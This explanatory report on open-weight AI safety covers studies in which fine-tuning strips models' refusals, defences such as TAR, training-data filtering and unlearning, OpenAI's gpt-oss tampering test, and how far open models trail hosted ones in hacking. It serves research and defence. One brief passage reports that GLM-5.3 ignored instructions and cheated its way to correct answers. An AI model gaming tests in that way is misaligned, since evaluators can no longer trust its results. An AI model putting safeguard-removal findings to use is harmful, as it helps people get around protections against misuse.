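The team altered each model in nine ways. Two were harmless fine-tuning of the sort a business might do, six were kinds of fine-tuning meant to produce harmful answers, and one disturbed the model's internal state while it ran, without changing the weights. For each model and method, the team tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that met its conditions. Choosing the best of 40 attempts slightly overstates an attacker's success, but a real attacker can do the same.

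The measure of harm was StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1. An automated judge evaluates each harmful request and the model's response, and gives a high score if the response complies and is specific and convincing. The score is more informative than a compliance rate, which would count a vague or rambling answer as a success. However, a convincing answer can still be wrong.

The main condition was that the altered model could lose no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Qwen3-8B, for example, originally scored 59%, so the altered version had to score at least 53%. Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored only 18%. It had stopped refusing, but it had also lost most of the ability that would make its help useful. A study that ignored this loss would exaggerate how easily someone can produce a dangerous model. The limit is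 also a rough check on other abilities, because when a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by 10% or more, its scores in mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions usually fell too.

Even with the cap, every one of the 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The six malicious fine-tuning methods differed little, averaging between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models. Harmless fine-tuning did much less damage. On the ordinary version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious methods.

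A model can score high after tampering because its safeguards were already weak. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before any tampering. Some of the 21 models were also base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants.

After tampering, the Qwen assistants were generally less harmful than the Qwen base models, but the Llama assistants were more harmful than the Llama base models, especially at the smallest size. The tampered Llama assistants refused about as often as the tampered base models but seemed to give better answers to harmful requests. Post-training teaches a model to be helpful as well as to refuse, and an attacker who removes the refusals may keep the helpfulness.

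### What the defences achieved

Hossain and colleagues found that the five defended Llama models did little better than the undefended one, though two showed partial improvements. One resisted harmless fine-tuning somewhat better, with an average score of 0.26 instead of 0.35, but was no better against malicious methods. The other used TAR, a defence that simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses afterwards. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12.

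That protection greatly reduced the model's performance. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Lower capability may also explain part of TAR's apparent safety, because a less capable model tends to give less specific and convincing answers to harmful requests.

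The researchers then applied seven published defences themselves to three models of about 8 billion weights. Four changed the average score for malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 on the two models that already worked as assistants. Two others reduced the Llama models' general knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, roughly the score from random guessing, and still left their harmfulness scores at 0.70 or above. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average score for malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

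These defences offer some protection against a weaker attack. The team repeated the test with at most 64 training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, and with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. After the researchers tuned one defence's settings, it cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. The gains on other models were smaller. This test resembles a customer slipping a few harmful examples past the screening on a fine-tuning service, where the provider can limit the amount of training. No one can limit how much a person trains a model after downloading its weights, and under full-strength fine-tuning, harmfulness scores were at least 0.82 with every version of the tuned defences.

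Larger models don't seem to retain their safety training any better than smaller ones. In preliminary tests, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 after one kind of harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller version. These tests covered only one or two methods, and the largest open models are many times bigger than those tested. But the low price of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards gives no reason to expect very large models to be different.

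The publicity for the study slightly overstated its results. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as leading ones, but even the largest was small by current standards. Sirisha Rambhatla, a senior member of the team, called open-weight models essential to AI research and accountability, and said that closed models may have similar weaknesses. She did not conclude that developers should stop publishing weights.

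### Training against simulated tampering

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) retested TAR and a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the whole model. They found that simple methods requiring no fine-tuning obtained harmful answers to between 16% and 96% of requests.

As a remedy, they propose including this other sort of tampering in the training. The developer repeatedly makes a tampered copy of the model, measures how readily the copy produces harmful text, and adjusts the original so that the next tampered copy will produce it less readily. The method resembles TAR but simulates a different attacker, and a developer can use both together. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded against a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

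| Protection added to the model | Success after fine-tuning | Success after tampering without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 99% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| The new remedy | 77% | 65% |
| Both | 43% | 67% |

The new remedy helped against the tampering it simulated but not against fine-tuning. Adding TAR gave some protection against both, though an attacker who can choose the method would still succeed two times in three. That is better than 99%, but it may only briefly delay someone with a private copy, who can repeat a request as often as they like.

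The remedy also has drawbacks. On a smaller model, it raised wrongful refusals of harmless instructions from zero to 11%. Combining it with TAR adds TAR's own damage, which in these experiments included a drop from 68% to 47% on a general knowledge test.

Kuo and colleagues present their method as a first step, and a better version might do more. But they think defences built on refusal will stay vulnerable as long as the harmful knowledge is still in the model. A developer can prepare for many kinds of tampering, but an attacker needs only one that the developer didn't prepare for, and every successful attack recovers the same knowledge.

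### Leaving the knowledge out

The alternative is to stop the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some learned from the full collection of text, and others from versions without material related to biological weapons.

The filter used a list of technical terms drawn from about 24,000 scientific documents on sensitive biology. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. The stricter version of the filter removed all the others. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which could return the harmless ones to the training data. The filtering took little computing because checking for words is quick.

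The researchers tested the models with questions about biology related to weapons, such as which mutations appeared in laboratory work on bird flu. Experts had written these questions as a harmless substitute for asking how to build weapons. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer would score 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a harder format in which the model could not compare the choices. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance.

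The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated ability. However, removing more than 8% of the documents might have effects that standard tests miss.

They then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge either.

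The attack took only about 17 hours on two powerful processors, so O'Brien and colleagues hope the difficulty of finding suitable text will hinder attackers more than the computing required. The researchers who made the collection of sensitive biology and its test questions spent over $200,000, and making a collection that taught real weapons work would require rarer expertise. Nobody yet knows how good an attacker's collection would have to be. Much of the biology in this experiment came from published papers, so a patient attacker could start with those.

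A model can also use information that it didn't learn in training. When the researchers gave the filtered models a summary of a scientific paper, the models answered questions about it well. A downloaded model with access to web search can get information in much the same way. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a model adds little, because its user could find the same information by searching. This seems to overlook that a novice may not know what to search for or how to interpret it. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model ignorant of biology may also be worse at searching, as human novices are, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

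This weakness could be useful for hosted models. A provider could train a model without dangerous biology material and connect it to a specialist library only for vetted researchers. Someone who jailbroke the public version would then get much less dangerous information from it.

The experiment was small by commercial standards. The models lacked the usual training to work as assistants and were less capable than other open models of their size. Larger models learn more from each document, so a filter that misses a few dangerous documents may work less well for them. Casper and colleagues also say that a capable model might infer dangerous facts from harmless ones, which no filter would prevent.

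### Unlearning

Once a model is trained, it is too late to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but the developer can try to suppress that knowledge by adjusting the weights, which is called unlearning. One well-regarded method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing while harmless text does not.

In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well before any tampering. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering in the harder format. But circuit breaking quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on the encyclopaedia articles. Those articles contained no dangerous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. A developer that tested only the released version could not have seen this.

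Other unlearning methods have had similar trouble. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best have consistently failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether this limit is fundamental or whether researchers have not run the methods for long enough, or early enough in training.

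Unlearning can still add protection to filtering. Models with circuit breaking resisted using dangerous information even when researchers gave them the answer, which models with filtering alone could not do. Combining the two methods therefore covered more cases than either alone, but it failed against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing text.

The same team also tried training models on false biology, hoping that false information would be harder to displace than missing information. This didn't work, and often made the filtered models score higher on the test. The researchers suspect that the invented documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

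### OpenAI's worst-case test

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) based OpenAI's tampering test of gpt-oss on a hypothetical attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch.

Researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its abilities. This was largely expected, and most of the study is about how much more dangerous the model could become. The team trained one version on biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

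The biology version improved a great deal, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered model scored higher than experts, who got about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's best hosted models, on one of the company's own tests and lower on the rest. SecureBio, an outside group, ran four more tests and found the two models about equal overall.

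Training gpt-oss on hacking improved its results on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, where it had to chain several steps together, the altered model solved nothing without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove.

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that neither version reached its "High" level, at which a model could, for instance, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights.

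OpenAI was testing its own model, and its test may have missed something. Wallace and colleagues had little data on some skills and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. But they also did not give the rival open models comparable hostile training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

The gpt-oss results on filtering seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved several collections of biology text. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The most likely explanation is that a fact that appeared in 1,000 documents would still appear in about 500 after the halving, which may be enough for a model to learn it. Casper and colleagues also think the details of a filter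 may matter a lot, but developers rarely publish enough of them for a proper comparison.

Hadley complains that major open-weight releases come without a test of whether their refusals can be removed. The study is a clear exception, since OpenAI removed the refusals and published the result.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company decided to release its Inkling models, mainly by considering their marginal risk compared with existing open models, as OpenAI had done for gpt-oss. The company points out that a model held back today may become less risky as circumstances change.

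### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot reported removing material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much more capable model than those in *Deep Ignorance*. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places it in the class of models with about 3 trillion weights, more than 400 times their size. Moonshot also published a comparison with a version trained with the cyberattack material included. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

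| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker who tried to exploit the same flaw several times, or moved on to another, might hardly notice the difference.

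Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing the comparison. The figures show how much the filter lowered the model's score. OpenAI could only estimate this effect for gpt-oss by using a different model. The figures do not show how much fine-tuning would recover the lost 9.5 points, so they cannot replace a tampering test.

They are also a poor test of filtering in general. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, Moonshot removed attack material only from the post-training data, and the new model still had whatever its base had learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered all the training data from the start.

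Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own test it succeeded, because DeepSeek's model scored higher. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched Anthropic's restricted June model on three new simulated networks, and that no open-weight model had reached this level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. A model can evidently lose some of its skill at exploiting individual flaws and still be the best open model at carrying out a long attack.

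### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Filtering works best when dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts in a small number of documents. If the papers that describe the effect of a particular mutation are removed from the training data, a model is unlikely to work it out from novels and news reports. Hacking depends much more on general skills. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read code, notice where it might go wrong, try something and learn from the result. Fixing an ordinary bug takes the same skills, which no developer would remove from a coding model.

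The failures of gpt-oss support this explanation. Wallace and colleagues found that the model trained on hacking challenges mostly struggled with general problems, such as managing its time badly, having trouble with its tools, and giving up too soon on promising ideas. Browsing the web helped it in only about 4% of cases, so it rarely failed for lack of facts. A later model that is better at long tasks in general would avoid many of those mistakes without training on any documents about attacks. Moonshot AI advertises major advances in coding in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and these may account for much of the jump in the model's hacking score even after the cuts.

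A model can also learn to attack software by practising. A developer can set up a program with a flaw, let the model attack it thousands of times, and have a computer check whether each attempt worked. This way, the model can learn methods that were never in its training text. Biology has few equivalents, because someone has to grow the cells and wait for the results.

A filter strong enough to stop a model from helping cyberattackers would probably also make it worse at defence, a problem that Casper and colleagues list as unsolved. Biology has a similar problem, since vaccine researchers study dangerous viruses, but far fewer people need that knowledge than need secure software.

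Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering out narrower scientific topics did not give lasting protection. The successful filtering experiments also measured answers to written questions, which barely test the practical work needed to make a weapon. A filtered model might fail the test and still help someone organise a laboratory or understand a paper they had found elsewhere.

Filtering training data does little to prevent many other harms. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data with toxic text removed, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect this is because writing abuse requires no specialised knowledge. A model can produce it by recombining ordinary language, and may even need training on some toxic text to recognise what it should refuse. Fraud, too, often requires little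 specialised knowledge, since a model that can write a polite letter for a bank can also write one impersonating a bank.

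## What unrestricted models can do, and how far they trail the best hosted ones

Removing a model's refusals is cheap and hard to prevent, but the danger depends on the model. An altered copy of a weak model may attempt any task and do most of them badly. The best hosted models are much more capable, but their providers try to stop them from helping criminals. A criminal choosing between the two has to weigh the altered model's fewer refusals against its lower capability.

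### How much more altered models comply

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested weakened safeguards, and found 8,608 repositories, the pages where people post a model's files. Sokhansanj then gave 20 of the altered models unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulation. The average compliance rate was 80.0% for altered models and 19.2% for unmodified ones. Compliance rose consistently across requests that could lead to fraud, psychological manipulation, physical harm or social disorder.

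The altered models still failed to comply with a fifth of the requests, so the label "uncensored" is partly advertising. The unmodified models complied with nearly a fifth, so people could have got some of what an altered model gives them from the original. The sample was also small, with only twenty models, all from October 2025 or earlier.

Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley runs, found higher rates in two altered models during the 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%. The pilot covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The testers drew requests from 26 subcategories of their list of 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, and graded nearly 2,500 responses.

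Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. Another 15% opened with a refusal or warning but then gave the content anyway, so a test that checked only the first sentence would have made the models seem much safer. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when only the stated purpose of the request changed. An altered model therefore helps people a lot if they say they want to hurt someone, but less if they hide this, because many ordinary models may already answer them.

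The testers also tried to measure uplift. They used software to search the web for what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how much the model added. About a third of responses gave real help beyond that. Fifteen of the 27 models gave answers about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went further than public sources, though one such answer was enough for a model to be counted. The result also depends on how good the search was.

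The pilot's numbers are rough because they rest on about 90 responses per model, so the rate for a model near the middle of the range could easily be off by ten percentage points. Each test was a single question with no follow-up and no jailbreak, so a persistent user would probably get more harmful answers. Every request was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have ranked safest. Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, but the test included too few hosted models (four) to show whether hosted models generally refuse more than open ones.

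### What removal does to a model's abilities

Removing refusals can damage a model, but the TamperBench experiments show that the damage can be small. Hossain and colleagues got that result by trying many settings and keeping the best one. A hobbyist who posts the first version that stops refusing may do more damage, so circulating copies probably vary in quality more than laboratory ones.

There is less evidence about the largest models, where removing safety controls is less reliable, though researchers have done it with Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. Altered models can also behave quite differently from their originals. For example, a general knowledge test would not show whether a model that had stopped refusing had also become more willing to go along with a user's mistaken plan.

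Many altered models also lose some accuracy because people compress them to fit on home computers, storing each weight with fewer digits. More than half of the models in Sokhansanj's survey came in a file format designed for consumer hardware, although the most downloaded ones were not compressed. Mild compression seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reproduced Z.ai's own results on two tests using a version of the model at half its original precision.

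### Why compliance is not competence

Sokhansanj found that altered models with 14 billion weights sometimes complied at least as often as altered models with 70 billion. Compliance doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, because agreeing to a request takes no skill. A small model can agree to design a weapon as readily as a large one, but larger models generally know more and reason better.

The capability gap matters most in long tasks. Suppose two models agree to every request, but one gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time and the other 98%. The first will complete the whole task about 11% of the time (0.8^10) and the second about 82% (0.98^10). A user who can spot a wrong step and ask again will do much better than 11%. Mistakes are easier to spot in computer code, where the user can see whether the program runs, than in chemistry. So a weak unrestricted model is most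 useful to people who already have some expertise, though they need it least.

A model can also comply with a request but give almost no useful information. CAISI checked how many of the relevant details GLM-5.2 included in its answers to malicious hacking questions, and found that the most effective public jailbreak tended to make the answers less detailed. This measure doesn't show whether the details are correct, and CAISI's biology test didn't check accuracy either.

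Weak models can still contribute to serious crimes, because a criminal can use more than one model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites researchers who developed ransomware by using an unrestricted model together with a more capable one that still had its safeguards.

### How AISI measured the lag

The quality of an unrestricted model depends mainly on the open-weight model it was adapted from. AISI therefore compared the best open-weight models with earlier hosted models, looking for the most recent one that each could match. The lag is the time between the two releases.

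AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were the most capable hacking models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was five months behind.

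In the second kind of test, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. That gap is the upper end of AISI's range of four to seven months. In 2025, the same kind of comparison gave a range of six to ten months.

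AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. They were also easier than most real targets, because they had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. When a model got stuck, the testers could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. The open models might have done slightly better if AISI had tried to maximize their performance. The estimate covers only hacking, so it does not show how far open models trail in biology.

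The lag also changes between releases. It is shortest just after a strong open model comes out, which is when AISI measured it. It then grows each time a company releases a better hosted model, until the next strong open model appears. People preparing defences therefore can't count on a fixed number of months.

Open models make up for some of their weakness by being cheap. At advertised prices, a full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes gets through a difficult step, but not if the step is beyond its ability.

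### A lag in months can hide a large gap

CAISI made similar estimates for GLM-5.2. It rated the model equal to Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, and equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months.

CAISI combined the results of many tests into a single figure using a statistical method that psychologists developed for school examinations. It gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The probability that the model completes the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. The method can compare models that took different tests, but it assumes that what is hard for one model is hard for all, so it can't describe a model that is good at one part of hacking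 and poor at another.

The separate results vary a great deal.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 95.5% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Exploiting flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

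The models score nearly the same in mathematics and science, mostly because the questions have become too easy to separate them. GLM-5.2 did much worse on long practical tasks. Z.ai had ranked it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a coding test that CAISI kept private so that no developer could train on it.

This helps explain some excited headlines about GLM-5.2. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that the model performed roughly as well as Anthropic's restricted model at finding software flaws. That may well be true, but finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. The last row of the table comes from ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, and scores how far the model gets towards taking control. A model can get a respectable score for partial progress without producing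 a complete attack.

Anthropic describes sharp jumps in difficulty. Every language model tested could trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 could do anything useful from there, and only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of the compartment where V8 confines untrusted code. Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, gained full control with none of the 41 in American and British government tests, while the top hosted models averaged 20. So in July an open model could trail the top hosted models by only months and still lack the ability that had worried people about Mythos Preview. AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would make the same jump.

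### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 repeated most of it within about four months. GLM-5.3 and its predecessor share a base model, so the improvement came from post-training. Axios reports that the company trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments. According to GLM-5.3's model card, the gains were largest in the later stages of an attack, where it more than doubled its predecessor's scores.

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview, according to a Spanish-language company blog post, *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026). Chance alone would often produce a difference of that size even if the two models were equally good.

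Anthropic's commercial interest is a poor explanation for the exploit result, because announcing that a free model nearly equals its own restricted one is bad advertising. That interest is a better reason to be careful with Fasano and colleagues' finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak.

Other testers support the finding that GLM-5.3 is far better than its predecessor:

- Z.ai's own ExploitBench score was 54.4%, according to Baptista and Chen. CAISI had measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, though the conditions may have differed.
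- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- CAISI's September assessment ranked it first among open-weight models for hacking.

None of these shows that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best hosted models. By August, Anthropic had a stronger restricted model, Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's published comparison. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of finding known flaws, so, like GLM-5.2, it was closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

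The model was also unreliable. The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the same evaluation. Such unreliability would frustrate criminals too, but those who can try many times need only one success.

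Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 further behind than Anthropic does. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index of hacking ability on which GLM-5.3 matched the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The estimates most likely differ because the index measures general hacking ability, while Anthropic tested the particular skill in which GLM-5.3 had improved most.

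The newest result is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks. The table compares these results.

| Open-weight model | Test | Hosted model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
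| GLM-5.3 | Barry, index of hacking ability | The best of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, working exploits | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, three new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate for hacking, and the latest result gives no sign that the lag is growing.

### What the lag means for an attacker

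These tests mostly used open models as their developers released them, and CAISI says it tested no versions with the refusals removed. This makes little difference for hacking, because the models hardly refused during the tests. GLM-5.2 declined most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious questions but refused none of its ten exploit-development tasks. Its scores are therefore a fair guide to what an altered copy could do, less any damage from the alteration. In biology, where developers train models to refuse more, testing the released model could badly underestimate what an altered copy can do, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss.

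CAISI also switched off the hosted models' external safeguards when it measured their ability. That is the right way to compare the models, but a criminal with an ordinary account gets them with the safeguards on. With its standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed only a small fraction of the exploit tasks that it could do for vetted defenders. For someone who can't get round those safeguards, a much weaker open model may be the most capable one available for the tasks that hosted models block. Attackers can use the best hosted models' full ability only if they jailbreak one or steal a vetted account.

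### What people can run privately

The strongest open-weight models are too big for home computers. A model's weights have to fit in memory for it to run at a reasonable speed. The memory needed, in bytes, is roughly the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight.

| Size of model | At 16 bits per weight | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB |
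| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 744 billion (GLM-5.2) | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

A good laptop can hold the first of these after compression, and an expensive desktop can hold the second. GLM-5.2 needs far more memory. CAISI ran it at 8 bits on data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H200, which has 141 GB of memory, and the weights alone would fill more than five of those. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3 only 320 billion weights, which is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's statement that the two models share a base. Even a model of that size would need 160 GB at 4 bits.

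The estimate of four to seven months therefore applies to people who can use a data centre. Someone who runs a model at home has to choose a smaller one or severely compress a large one, and will be further behind the best hosted models. Sokhansanj notes that ordinary computer memory can replace the faster memory on a graphics chip, but the model then runs more slowly. The slower speed matters a great deal for an attack that takes millions of words of trial and error, though it may not matter to someone who wants one answer.

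Renting cloud servers removes most of this limit. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers, and anyone with enough money can do the same. The cloud company knows who is paying but may not know which model the customer has installed. A gang that rents servers this way can run the full model without its developer's filters and without buying chips.

Inference providers make it easier still, since the customer doesn't have to install anything. They offer leading open models soon after release. NVIDIA's page *GLM-5.2*, for example, offers Z.ai's model of that name. Providers can add their own filters and close accounts, so their customers give up some of the secrecy of a private copy. But if a provider adds no filters, the model has only its built-in refusals, and GLM-5.2 had almost none for exploit development.

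Few providers seem to offer models with the refusals removed. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers' models. That could be because demand is weak, because providers are cautious, or because people who want such models prefer to run them privately. There is no technical barrier, though. A company that has the chips to serve GLM-5.3 could serve a copy with the refusals removed on the same machines, and its customers would need only an account.

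## Who uses unrestricted models, and what harm is documented

The best evidence of harm is an incident in which investigators know what happened and which model the offender used. The sale of criminal AI services is weaker evidence, because customers may be paying for something useless. Laboratory tests show only what a model did for a tester, not whether it has helped a criminal. An estimate based on a model's general ability is weaker still, because it can be made even if nobody has misused the model.

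By this standard, the evidence is much stronger for sexual images than for biological weapons. Many of the confirmed cases involve unaltered chatbots.

| Harm | Strongest public evidence | Models involved |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children and of real adults | Confirmed images in large numbers | Mostly altered open-weight image models, but also an ordinary hosted one |
| Hacking and extortion | Confirmed attacks | Hosted models, sometimes jailbroken, and some open-weight models |
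| Terrorism and mass violence | Confirmed attacks and plots by people who had consulted AI | Ordinary chatbots in the best-documented cases |
| Biological weapons | Laboratory trials and written tests | Models under test |

### What people make unrestricted models for

Lin and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to connect unrestricted language models with crime. Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models, too many to test, so the researchers traced which models were built from which others. If someone builds a model from an unrestricted one and trains it on toxic text, the new model is probably unrestricted too, even if its description omits this.

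The researchers gathered 17,104 models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and linked them to one another and to 1,309 training datasets. They labelled some models from their descriptions, and an automated system used the links to classify the rest. It identified 11,598 as unrestricted. The researchers tested 84 of these and judged all 84 to be unrestricted. On 55 harmful requests, unrestricted models complied 69% of the time on average, compared with 23% for ordinary models. Sokhansanj found a similar gap with different models and requests.

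About three-quarters of the 11,598 models were compressed versions of other models, so the number of distinct models is much smaller. The count also includes ordinary models that their developers released with little or no refusal training. Seven of these, from the French company Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, account for about 40% of all downloads in the study. People download such models for many purposes, so the download figures are a poor measure of demand for models with their refusals removed.

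The makers' own descriptions are more informative. The table gives the most common purposes, and a model can appear in more than one row.

| Purpose, according to the model's description | Number of models |
|---|---|
| General unrestricted content | 5,056 |
| Erotic or other adult role-play | 3,446 |
| Sexual content | 2,411 |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 |
| Violent content | 832 |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 |
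| Hacking | 413 |

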